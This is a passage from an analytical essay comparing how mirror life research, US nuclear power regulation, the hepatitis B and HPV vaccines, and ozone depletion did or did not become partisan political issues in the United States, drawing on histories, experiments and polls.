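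Earlier steps fall under the policy's rules for *potentially* dangerous work, which an independent body must review. Research is potentially dangerous if relevant experts would expect a dangerous outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. On this reading, a chemist making one mirror protein for a drug should need no special review, but an experiment that assembled many mirror parts might, and the threshold would move as the technology improved. This roughly matches what the 2024 article asked for, although it leaves the difficult judgement about precursors to scientists, universities and funding agencies.

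The funding ban does not cover privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences funding must report potentially dangerous research paid for by others, but a company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar controls. Charo had warned that funding conditions become less effective as the federal share of research shrinks. In September 2026, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu reported that no government had yet passed a law against creating mirror life.

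### Neither party's cause

Neither American party appears to have taken up mirror life, and no bill in Congress appears to name it. The closest is the U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), which Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced in April. It would require the government's next biodefence threat assessment to analyse the risks of misuse or accidents in engineering biology, identify gaps in the rules and propose legislation. Officials would have to consult researchers who had received no federal grant or contract for five years, whom the government cannot easily control through funding conditions. Budd cited COVID-19 to show how devastating biological threats can be, but did not blame a laboratory or an official, in *Kaine & Budd Introduce Bill to Boost Safety and Security*, published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine.

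Two sponsors from different parties are modest evidence of bipartisan support, especially for a bill that mainly orders a study. Polls would add little at this stage, because a majority of likely voters were unfamiliar even with gain-of-function research in May 2026, and their answers about mirror life would largely be guesses. So far, scientists, funders and officials have made the decisions, and biologists have issued most of the public warnings.

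Mirror life is a useful test of whether every new danger becomes a partisan issue in a polarised country. The *Science* article appeared weeks after a bitter presidential election, and the dispute has coincided with the hearings on Fauci. Mirror life and gain-of-function research raise similar fears about an organism escaping from a laboratory, and the same federal policy now covers both. Yet only gain-of-function research became entangled in party politics, so general hostility between the parties cannot explain the difference on its own.

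The pandemic may be one reason gain-of-function research became partisan and mirror life has not, since mirror life has no victims and no official to blame. Mirror life also has no industry to defend it and no link to an older moral quarrel. Charo observed that the debate had been about harmful consequences, with no religious argument over the origin of life, unlike the debates about cloning and embryos. Any of these differences might be enough, or the parties may not have noticed a hypothetical organism that only specialists discuss. Two years is also a short time, since the parties took about eight years after the bird flu papers to divide over anything connected with gain-of-function research.

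Imperiale thought that the gain-of-function debate had gone wrong partly because people stopped distinguishing between dangerous experiments and routine ones. He urged scientists to keep mirror molecules separate from mirror life in public, and worried that the term "mirror life" might lead people to accuse them of playing God. The footnote creates another risk by tying mirror organisms to a policy that many infectious disease researchers dislike and that a Republican administration has promoted as its own achievement. A later Democratic president who repealed the whole policy would also remove the ban on funding mirror life, perhaps without objecting to the ban itself.

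## Nuclear power and the loss of trust in its regulator

Specialists and officials have made nearly all the decisions about mirror life so far, and nuclear power in the United States began in much the same way. From 1946 a single agency controlled the technology, a sympathetic committee in Congress oversaw it, and hardly anyone else had enough information to object. Leaving nuclear power to experts did not keep politics out of it. By the mid-1970s people were fighting over it in hearing rooms, courts and state elections, and Congress had abolished the agency.

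### One agency with two jobs

The five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) at first worked mainly on weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the AEC to promote the new industry while protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these duties proved incompatible, although both men worked as historians for the agency that inherited the AEC's safety role. Officials hurried because they feared the Soviet Union would build power reactors first. In 1955 one commissioner, Willard Libby, said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the technology at birth.

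The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, had been "an effective board of directors" for the atomic programme, according to TIME's *Dangerous Deadlock* (1953). Its main complaint about the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was that it was too slow. In 1956 two of the committee's Democrats, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, proposed a bill for the government to build six pilot plants. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman under the Republican President Eisenhower, wanted private companies to build them instead, and the bill narrowly failed. Expert control did not keep party politics out even in these years, but the dispute was over who should build reactors, and both sides wanted more of them.

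The same year, a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. A panel of outside experts told the AEC that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there "without public hazard". While the AEC was still considering the application, Strauss had let slip that he planned to attend the groundbreaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan.

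The Joint Committee, whose members were nuclear power's strongest supporters in Congress, was furious, partly because the AEC had not told it about the report. In 1957 it added reforms to a bill that the AEC badly wanted. The bill would provide $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor, on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The reforms made the panel's reports public and required a public hearing on every reactor application, and opponents of nuclear power later used those hearings.

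### Dissent from inside

Utilities ordered four nuclear plants in 1965 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) grew by about 50% and its caseload by about 600%. The new reactors were much larger than any in operation, and a larger core gives off more heat after it shuts down. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency supply failed, molten fuel could break through the containment building. The public's safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency core cooling system, which was supposed to flood the core before the fuel melted.

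In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. They electrically heated a simulated core nine inches long, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant away from the core, and about 90% of the coolant flowed out through the break. A power station's core was 144 inches long and its pipes were different, so the tests could not show that a real system would fail. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC used to judge whether reactors were safe.

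The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and even withheld the results from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules, hoping to settle the matter before licensing slowed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest against the misuse of technology, called the rules vague and meaningless, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. Other critics demanded a moratorium on new licences. The AEC then held public hearings that took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

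Daniel Ford, one of the leading challengers at the hearings, was still in his twenties and had studied economics, according to the profile *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that local opponents of nuclear plants also had to learn reactor engineering and regulatory law to be taken seriously. The hearings led to only small, though important, changes in the rules. They had a much larger effect on the AEC's reputation, which suffered because its own experts disagreed with one another in public.

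The dispute over radiation limits also began with insiders. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the AEC, calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, there would be 17,000 extra cases of cancer a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. The AEC replied that the whole population could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary, and most radiation specialists took its side. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3% of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1% of that permitted in gases. Yet in June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted releases by a factor of about 100. It meant to reassure people, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

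### Courts, states and an accident

A 1970 law required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to discuss most environmental questions at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised them. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery of the Act". James Schlesinger, who became AEC chairman that summer, accepted the ruling. In October he told the nuclear industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles.

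The AEC also alienated environmentalists who had been undecided about nuclear power. Nuclear plants warmed the rivers and lakes they used for cooling, which could harm fish. The AEC said the law gave it no authority to regulate the warm water, and the courts agreed. The AEC then opposed bills that would have given it that authority unless they also covered coal plants. Utilities eventually installed cooling towers and ponds and the dispute faded, but by then many environmentalists had become firm opponents of nuclear power. In 1972 the AEC had to abandon a plan to store radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine after the state's geologist and other scientists challenged the site.

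The 1973 oil embargo finally led to the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission. President Nixon wanted an agency that could license reactors faster, while critics wanted one that did not promote them. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power therefore favoured a split, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that President Ford signed the law splitting the agency on 11 October 1974, and that the NRC took over safety the following January, while a separate agency took over research and development.

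In 1976 activists also put measures to restrict new nuclear plants on the ballot in California and six other states, and voters rejected all seven.

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle. About half the core melted. Over five days about 144,000 people left the area, as officials gave conflicting accounts and newspapers warned of a hydrogen explosion. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that could be attributed to the accident.

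Afterwards the NRC required utilities to plan for evacuating everyone within ten miles of a plant. It could not force states to take part, and New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Massachusetts did the same for Seabrook, just over the border in New Hampshire. Seabrook entered commercial service, but Shoreham never did.

### The collapse of a policy monopoly

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their influential book on American policymaking, Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power as their main example of a policy monopoly. A definition quoted in Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011) describes such a monopoly as an institution that makes the policy and limits who can take part, together with a powerful idea that supports the institution. For nuclear power, the AEC, the Joint Committee and the industry made the decisions, and the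 supporting idea was that the atom could bring peaceful progress as well as bombs.

People shut out of a policy monopoly have a reason to take their case to another venue, where officials or judges may have different concerns and need not accept the insiders' description of the issue. The Calvert Cliffs judges, for example, had to decide whether the AEC had obeyed an environmental law, not whether a cooling system worked. A success in one venue attracts attention, which draws in more participants and opens other venues, so policy that has hardly changed for decades can change very quickly.

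Baumgartner and Jones tested the theory on eight issues, from nuclear power to child abuse. They coded articles from the New York Times and from American magazines indexed in the Readers' Guide, and combined them with congressional records, lists of associations, stock indices and regulatory data. They plotted how attention to each issue, its image, and policy changed over the decades. They argue that every policy has competing images, but public attention tends to settle on one at a time.

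Other sources support the general pattern for nuclear power. Walker and Wellock describe press coverage in the 1950s as overwhelmingly positive. In *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, Lichter reports that hearings in Congress and at regulatory agencies had multiplied and become sharper in tone by the early 1980s, but warns against assuming that officials had become as wary of nuclear power as the public. Trends like these are weak evidence of cause, because critical hearings may have produced critical articles, or the reverse, or journalists and legislators may both have been reacting to real safety problems.

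Baumgartner and Jones probably also exaggerate how fast the public changed its mind. They write that two decades after 1955, Americans were "just as firmly convinced" that nuclear power was dangerous as they had once been that it would be cheap. But voters rejected all the 1976 ballot measures to restrict nuclear power, and in one survey, opponents of building new plants did not outnumber supporters until after Three Mile Island. Judges, activists and environmental groups seem to have turned against the AEC years before most of the public turned against new reactors.

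When experts lost control of nuclear power, the issue became political but not immediately partisan. The dispute set the industry against environmentalists, while Congress could still agree across party lines to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. This fits the theory, which doesn't require the newcomers to a dispute to be political parties.

### Would another regulator have done better?

Nuclear power may have been bound to cause conflict, whoever regulated it. Fallout from weapons tests had made Americans anxious about radiation by the early 1960s. Protests helped stop plants planned for New York City and for Bodega Bay in California in 1963 and 1964, years before the Idaho tests. A more candid agency would still have had to deal with that fear, although the AEC made this harder by also running the weapons programme. France also had nuclear weapons, yet by the end of the century it got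 more than 75% of its electricity from nuclear power and had cancelled only two plants. The link with weapons therefore did not make the American outcome inevitable. But France differed in many other ways, including having a state-owned electricity company, so the comparison cannot isolate the regulator's effect.

The industry's financial trouble is another possible explanation. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that changes in financial and energy markets in the early 1970s weakened the industry first. Its supporters then defended it politically, which gave opponents a visible target, most clearly at Seabrook. The industry was in trouble early. Davis notes in *What Is the Half-Life of a Nuclear Revival?* that it had reached a plateau before Three Mile Island. But the financial explanation fits the mass protests of the later 1970s better than it fits the loss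 of trust in the AEC, because Walker and Wellock find public distrust already growing in the summer of 1971, when utilities were complaining that the AEC licensed plants too slowly.

Some of that distrust came from the Vietnam War, which had damaged confidence in government generally, and had little to do with reactors. After hearing a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate a critic of the AEC, one student said the expert sounded good but could not be believed because "He works for the government."

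Three Mile Island is the best evidence that a different regulator would not have been enough to preserve public trust. By 1979 the NRC had regulated safety for four years and had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet the accident still badly damaged its credibility. However, the NRC had inherited the AEC's unresolved safety questions and poor reputation, so the accident was not quite a fair test of a separate regulator.

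Some conflict was likely under any arrangement, but the AEC made it worse by concealing its own experts' doubts. In 1956 and 1971, its scientists and advisers identified serious uncertainties, and the commissioners played them down. Once people learned of this, they had good reason to distrust the AEC's assurances on other subjects, including radiation limits, where most specialists thought it was right. NIH faced a similar problem after 2020 because it both funded and oversaw the research in Wuhan. The AEC's record is an argument against letting the promoter of a technology control what its experts can say in public, not against relying on experts.

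### The parties since then

Republicans have supported nuclear power more than Democrats every time Pew has asked since 2016, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025). In the 1950s, by contrast, Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build reactors faster. The table also uses figures from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026), Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) and Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026).

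| Poll and question | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2020: favour more nuclear plants | 53% | 37% | 16 points |
| Pew Research Center, spring 2025: same question | 69% | 52% | 17 points |
| Pew Research Center, 2022: government should encourage nuclear power | 42% | 32% | 10 points |
| Pew Research Center, March 2026: same question | 54% | 38% | 16 points |
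| Gallup, March 2025: favour using nuclear energy | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| Gallup, March 2026: want more emphasis on nuclear power | 52% | 42% | 10 points |
| Gallup, March 2026: favour a nuclear plant in their own area | 59% | 40% | 19 points |

These figures do not show that the gap has generally narrowed. It barely moved on Pew's question about new plants and widened on its question about government encouragement. It narrowed on Gallup's question about emphasis, where Democratic support has risen by 10 points since 2021 and Republican support has risen slightly. But Gallup interviewed only about 1,000 people in 2026, so a change of a few points within one party could be due to chance. The 28-point gap in the 2025 Gallup poll is not directly comparable with the others, partly because Gallup counted independents separately even if they leaned towards a party.

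Nuclear power looks less partisan than it used to, mainly because other energy sources have become so divisive. In Gallup's 2026 poll, the parties were 59 points apart on wind power and 49 on solar, after a sharp fall in Republican support for both. Men and women differ more on nuclear power than the parties do. In Gallup's detailed tables (2026), 61% of men and 31% of women wanted more emphasis on it.

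Support has grown in both parties, and climate change is one likely reason. In Pew's 2025 survey, 40% of those who favoured more plants said it was because nuclear power was clean or low-carbon, a reason likely to appeal to Democrats. Voters also hear less disagreement among political leaders, since the Trump administration and members of Congress from both parties support expansion. The Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025) reports that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, has discussed new plants with Trump, though Democrats remain divided on the subject. The article also suggests that rising electricity prices, driven partly by data centres, may be increasing support.

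Few people hold strong views on nuclear power. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, found that most Americans think about it only when a pollster asks, and that their answers often reflect ideological and cultural identity. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy and only 5% strongly opposed it. Bisconti calls polarisation a myth of the past, but most respondents took a middle position, and the survey also includes advice on increasing support for nuclear power. People may feel more strongly when a company proposes a particular site. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 59% of Republicans said they would welcome a plant in their area, and 59% of Democrats said they would oppose one.

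## The hepatitis B and HPV vaccines

The vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are a closer comparison than American and French nuclear power. Both viruses spread through sex and can cause cancer, hepatitis B in the liver and HPV most notably in the cervix. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating all children against hepatitis B in the 1990s and all girls aged 11 or 12 against HPV in 2006.

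The CDC recommends vaccines, but each state decides which ones children need to attend school. By 1999, 41 states and the District of Columbia required the hepatitis B vaccine for daycare or some stage of education, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Critics Question Safety of Hepatitis B Vaccine* (1999). By contrast, *HPV Vaccination Mandates* (Colgrove, Abiola and Mello, 2010) found that legislators in 24 states introduced bills to require the HPV vaccine in 2006 and 2007, and only two of the bills succeeded. In both cases, precaution meant holding back the vaccine, or at least not requiring it, until there was more evidence that it was safe.

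### Merck's campaign

*A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) gives the fullest account of the difference. It blames a series of decisions by Merck, which made Gardasil, the first HPV vaccine.

Merck first asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for fast-track review of its HPV vaccine, Gardasil. Fast-track review is for treatments of serious diseases. Cervical cancer qualified because it killed about 3,000 American women a year, but the FDA knew of no comparable danger to men, so in June 2006 it approved the vaccine only for females. The vaccine does not help people who have already caught the virus, so the CDC recommended it for girls aged 11 and 12, before they were likely to become sexually active. Each step made medical sense, but the result was a vaccine against a sexually transmitted infection that was recommended only for young girls, and magazines ran headlines about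 promiscuity. Kahan and Landrum think an ordinary review would have led to approval for both sexes within three years. The FDA approved Gardasil for males in 2009.

Merck then paid for a national campaign to persuade state legislatures to require the vaccine. It probably wanted to establish Gardasil before GlaxoSmithKline could sell a competing vaccine, Cervarix. To lobby legislators, Merck funded Women in Government, a group that Kahan and Landrum describe as well known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Religious conservatives were bound to distrust it. Yet groups representing them had publicly promised not to oppose the vaccine's approval as long as states did not require it, so a quieter introduction might have been possible.

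Merck also had a conservative ally in Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas. In February 2007, Perry ordered that girls entering sixth grade, at about age 11, have the vaccine. His chief of staff had met aides to discuss the vaccine on the day Merck donated to the governor's campaign, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press (2007). Kahan and Landrum exaggerate when they call Merck's contributions large. The Texas Tribune's *On the Records* (2011) counted $16,000 for the 2006 campaign and $29,500 over ten years, while Perry claimed to have raised about $30 million in all. The personal connections looked worse, because one of Merck's lobbyists was Perry's former chief of staff, and the mother-in-law of his chief of staff at the time led Women in Government in Texas and chaired the state House's public health committee, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *Perry faces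 new heat for vaccine order*.

Merck suspended its lobbying campaign on 20 February, after talks with the CDC's vaccine advisers and the American Academy of Pediatrics (Pink Sheet's *Merck Halts Gardasil Lobbying Efforts Following Discussions With ACIP, AAP* (2007)). In April the Texas legislature overturned Perry's order, more than a year before it was due to take effect, according to MPR News' *Failed HPV requirement haunts Perry's campaign* (2011).

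The dispute was factional and only partly matched the division between the parties. The clearest camps were women's groups and religious conservatives. The Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports reproductive rights, noted that critics of the requirements included mainstream public health organisations as well as advocates of sexual abstinence. In 2011 Perry's most prominent critic was Michele Bachmann, a rival for the Republican presidential nomination.

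### The quieter route

Most states had added hepatitis B to their school requirements without a campaign of this kind. Kahan and Landrum explain that legislatures have traditionally delegated such decisions to public health officials. Connecticut's law, which they consider typical, requires the state's health commissioner to base vaccination standards on the schedules of the CDC's advisory committee and two medical societies. Interest groups gain little from publicising a decision they can hardly influence, so parents are likely to hear about a new vaccine first from their child's doctor.

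The Texas Department of Health began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for kindergarten in the late 1990s. In the Dallas Observer's *Unacceptable Risk*, an article critical of the requirement, one mother recalls agreeing to have her daughter vaccinated because the paediatrician, who had also treated the mother as a child, advised it. By contrast, the Cultural Cognition Project argues that most parents learned of the HPV proposal from cable television and other partisan news sources, where experts with visibly different values debated it.

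Rhode Island later used administrative rules to require the HPV vaccine for seventh-graders, starting in 2015. Virginia had passed a law requiring it after Merck agreed to build a factory in the state, but the exemption for parents was so broad that the law was unenforceable, according to *The feminization of HPV*. By April 2026 Hawaii also had a requirement, and *A comprehensive review of HPV vaccination policies in the United States* (Mohamed and Karimi, 2026) listed no other state with one.

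Vaccination rates also differed greatly. More than 90% of 13- and 14-year-olds had received the hepatitis B vaccine while states were fighting over the HPV vaccine. Kahan (2013) reported in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV series several years later. The controversy probably accounts for only part of this gap. The hepatitis B vaccine had been on the recommended schedule for longer, and most states required it, which raises vaccination rates whatever parents think. Cost matters too. Mohamed and Karimi report that at least 70% of adolescents now complete the HPV series in the northeastern states, most of which do not require it, and they credit much of this to state programmes that pay for vaccines.

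### An experiment on balanced arguments

Kahan and Landrum think the campaign triggered identity-protective cognition, in which people judged the vaccine by their own group's position on it. Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008; published in a psychology and law journal in 2010).

The researchers surveyed 1,538 American adults online in April and August 2007, having already scored their values on two scales. One ran from hierarchical (attached to traditional social roles) to egalitarian, and the other from individualist to communitarian (inclined to put the community's needs first). The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to worry most about the vaccine, because requiring it could seem to condone teenage sex and would interfere with parents' choices. They expected egalitarian communitarians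 to worry least.

Participants answered seven questions about the vaccine's risks and benefits, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 4. Higher scores meant seeing more risk relative to benefit. The researchers randomly assigned people within each wave of the survey:

- 254 people answered without reading any arguments.
- 252 people first read one argument for vaccinating all girls and one against, without learning who had written either.
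- 1,032 people read the same two arguments next to photographs of their supposed authors, who were fictional experts. Each expert had a list of invented books that revealed his values, such as *The War on American Manhood*.

The table gives the scores that the researchers' statistical model predicts for a typical member of each group.

| What participants saw | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Difference |
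|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both arguments, no authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Experts taking the side expected from their values | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Experts taking the opposite side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Experts equally close to the participant's own values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

Giving the two groups the same balanced information made them disagree more. They disagreed most when hierarchical individualists read the case against the vaccine from an expert who shared their values and the case for it from an expert with opposite values. The disagreement nearly disappeared when the experts swapped sides. Who makes an argument can therefore matter about as much as its content, at least for people who know little about the subject.

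Kahan and colleagues did not recommend recruiting experts to argue for positions that people with their values usually oppose, because the public might notice and feel manipulated. They pointed to Perry, a conservative whose support for the vaccine was surprising until Merck's donations provided another explanation. They preferred public debates with people of varied values on each side.

The findings have weaknesses. The widening from 0.16 to 0.57 was statistically significant only when the researchers considered both scales together. The effect of the arguments did not differ significantly along either scale alone. Reading both arguments also raised the average score from 2.31 to 2.81, so people became more worried overall, including egalitarian communitarians. A campaigner for the vaccine might care more about that increase than about polarisation. In the part of the experiment with named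 experts, people's values and their closeness to the experts explained only about 7% of the variation in answers. The researchers recorded people's values rather than their party, so they did not measure a partisan gap.

The experiment also did not reproduce what had happened with hepatitis B, because no participants simply received advice from a trusted doctor. Even those who were shown no arguments began by reading that public health experts disagreed about vaccinating all girls. Kahan and Landrum's claim that parents of all kinds would have accepted the HPV vaccine from their paediatricians is a reasonable extension of the results, but the experiment did not test it.

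### Later tests of the theory

Kahan and Landrum also claim that people who reason better are more polarised on disputed issues because they are better at defending their group's position, but the evidence for this has held up badly.

The best-known support came from an experiment by Kahan and other colleagues in which people had to read a small table of results. Suppose, with invented figures, that gun deaths fell in 200 of the 300 cities that passed a gun law and in 80 of the 100 cities that did not. Deaths fell in a smaller share of the cities with the law (67%) than of those without it (80%), but a hasty reader may see only that 200 is more than 80 and conclude that the law worked. In the original experiment, people who were good with numbers were more likely to answer correctly, except when the correct answer conflicted with their politics.

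In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) repeated the test on five political topics with 2,355 Americans, about twice the original number. Skill with numbers helped people just as much when they disliked the correct answer. Of the ten earlier replications the paper cites, one, in Australia, succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The failures include a preregistered experiment on information about the pandemic by Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*. Research on the theory has also concentrated on a few issues, as *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* points out, so it is unclear how widely the theory applies.

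In the test by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were still 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. The effect was about 8 points after the researchers allowed for what people already believed about the topic, so different starting beliefs, like Daphne's and Rita's in Kahan's climate example, explain little of it. People probably do judge evidence partly by whether it suits their side, but clever people do not appear to do it more. Kahan and Landrum's account of the vaccines depends only on the first claim. A bias of 8 or 9 points could contribute to a public fight, but it seems too small to explain why there was a fight over one vaccine and not the other.

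### How well the vaccines match

The two vaccines were less alike than Kahan and Landrum suggest. They date the FDA's approval of the hepatitis B vaccine to the late 1990s, but the agency approved the first one in 1981. The CDC recommended vaccinating all infants in 1991 and all adolescents in 1995. Doctors had used the vaccine for a decade before the CDC recommended it for every infant, whereas states were considering HPV requirements within months of Gardasil's approval. Colgrove and colleagues list the HPV vaccine's newness among the obstacles to the bills, and *Lessons from the failure of human papillomavirus vaccine state requirements* also stresses how unexpectedly early the attempts to require it came. Merck might have met much less resistance if it had run the same campaign ten years later.

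The vaccines also differed in the age and sex of the children who received them. Parents of a newborn can think of hepatitis B as one more childhood disease, and the CDC pointed out that a child might catch it from an infected relative or even a bite at nursery. Parents of an 11-year-old girl could hardly consider the HPV vaccine without thinking about sex. Its connection to an existing quarrel over sexual morality might have caused trouble in any venue. The political climate had also changed by 2006, and Merck already had critics because it had made the painkiller Vioxx.

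The hepatitis B vaccine was also more controversial than Kahan and Landrum say. In 1999 a Republican congressman, John Mica, held a hearing at which parents and researchers blamed the vaccine for deaths and chronic illness. A group of physicians in Arizona called for a moratorium on giving it to schoolchildren until there was more research (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Doctors Call for Moratorium on Hepatitis B Vaccine*, 1999). The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly had objected to hospitals injecting newborns whose mothers tested negative for the virus. Federal officials replied that with ten million doses a year, some children would die soon after vaccination by coincidence.

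Republican supporters thus had an elite cue against the hepatitis B vaccine, but it did not produce a lasting national party fight at the time, possibly because most states had already decided and critics had few votes left to contest. That explanation would support the argument about venues, as would an episode in New Jersey, where legislators handled the question themselves. MPA Media, a chiropractic publisher, reported that after the state Assembly passed a bill to require the vaccine, a senator added an amendment to let parents decide.

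Comparing Texas with New Jersey on hepatitis B, and Rhode Island with Virginia on HPV, helps isolate the effect of who decides, because the vaccine is the same within each pair. But the paired states also differ in other ways, and four states are too few to show how much the choice of decision-maker mattered. Merck's legislative campaign very probably made the HPV dispute worse, but the evidence cannot show that the vaccine would have avoided a political fight without the campaign.

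### Hepatitis B since 2025

Kahan and Landrum describe state health boards as "effectively insulated from politics". In 2013 Kahan noted that most Americans did not share vaccine critics' hostility, and warned commentators against treating vaccines as another partisan issue like climate change. Much of this stability in vaccine politics depended on the CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, whose schedule many states follow.

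That committee became part of the dispute in 2025. In May, without waiting for outside advice, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., withdrew the recommendation that healthy pregnant women have a COVID-19 vaccine, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute. Late in the year the committee, which had new members by then, dropped its recommendation that every newborn receive a hepatitis B vaccine before leaving hospital. Parents and doctors would instead discuss the risks and benefits and decide for each child (Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence*). In March 2026 a federal judge blocked this and other changes to the vaccine schedule and restored the earlier recommendations while a lawsuit continued. The lawsuit alleged that the health department had broken the rules for appointing the committee's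 members.

The medical argument had changed little since 1999. Critics of vaccinating every newborn say that a baby whose mother tests negative has almost no risk of infection. Supporters reply that some children catch the virus from other people, and that infection in infancy is especially dangerous. About 90% of babies infected around birth develop a chronic infection, which can lead to liver cancer.

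Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, simulated 3.6 million children to the age of 20 to estimate the effect of changing the policy for babies whose mothers test negative. Delaying the first dose until two months would have raised chronic infections by 19%, and leaving the decision to parents and doctors would have raised them by 83%, according to ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*. Individual decisions did more damage than delay because they left many more children unprotected. Under that policy, 1.8 million children, half the total, were still vulnerable at 20, compared with 232,000 under universal vaccination at birth. The 83% figure therefore depends heavily on how many parents would never have their children vaccinated, which nobody yet knows.

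Vaccination began to fall more than two years before the committee voted, so the vote cannot have started the decline. *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026) discusses an analysis of the records of more than 1.3 million American infants. The share of newborns vaccinated within a day of birth was 79.8% in 2022 and began to fall in mid-2023. Masters attributes the decline to growing hesitancy about vaccines. By the first half of 2026, about a third of newborns were not getting the dose at birth, even though the court had restored the old recommendation in March.

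Some parents had evidently stopped following the committee's advice while its earlier members were still in place. After the membership changed, many of the committee's defenders stopped deferring to it too. The hepatitis B vaccine still had a long safety record, and an expert committee still set the schedule, but neither was enough to keep the question out of politics. An administrative body can keep a dispute quiet only while people on different sides trust its members, and a health secretary can quickly undermine that trust by replacing them. It is less clear how far voters have divided by party over this vaccine.

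Delegation also makes such changes spread faster. The Center for American Progress cites an estimate from an association of state health officials that almost 600 state and territorial laws and regulations refer to the committee's recommendations. When the committee changes its advice, many of these rules change too, without a vote in any legislature. This helped new vaccines reach schools quietly in the 1990s, but it let a disputed decision spread the same way in 2025. California's legislature responded by taking the question back and passing a law that preserved the HPV recommendations that were in force on 1 January 2025, whatever the federal committee later decided.

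## Ozone depletion and climate change

Ozone depletion and climate change, like the two vaccines, are similar risks that had very different political outcomes in the United States. Both are caused by gases people release in everyday life, both develop slowly and worldwide, and scientists warned about both before much harm was evident. Ozone depletion became a political issue in the mid-1970s and climate change in 1988. A Republican administration signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer thirteen years after the first warning, but climate change now has one of the widest partisan gaps in American polling.

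### From spray cans to Montreal

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what became of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone in a cycle:

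Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to react with another ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy many thousands. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. But in 1974 nobody had observed CFCs damaging it.

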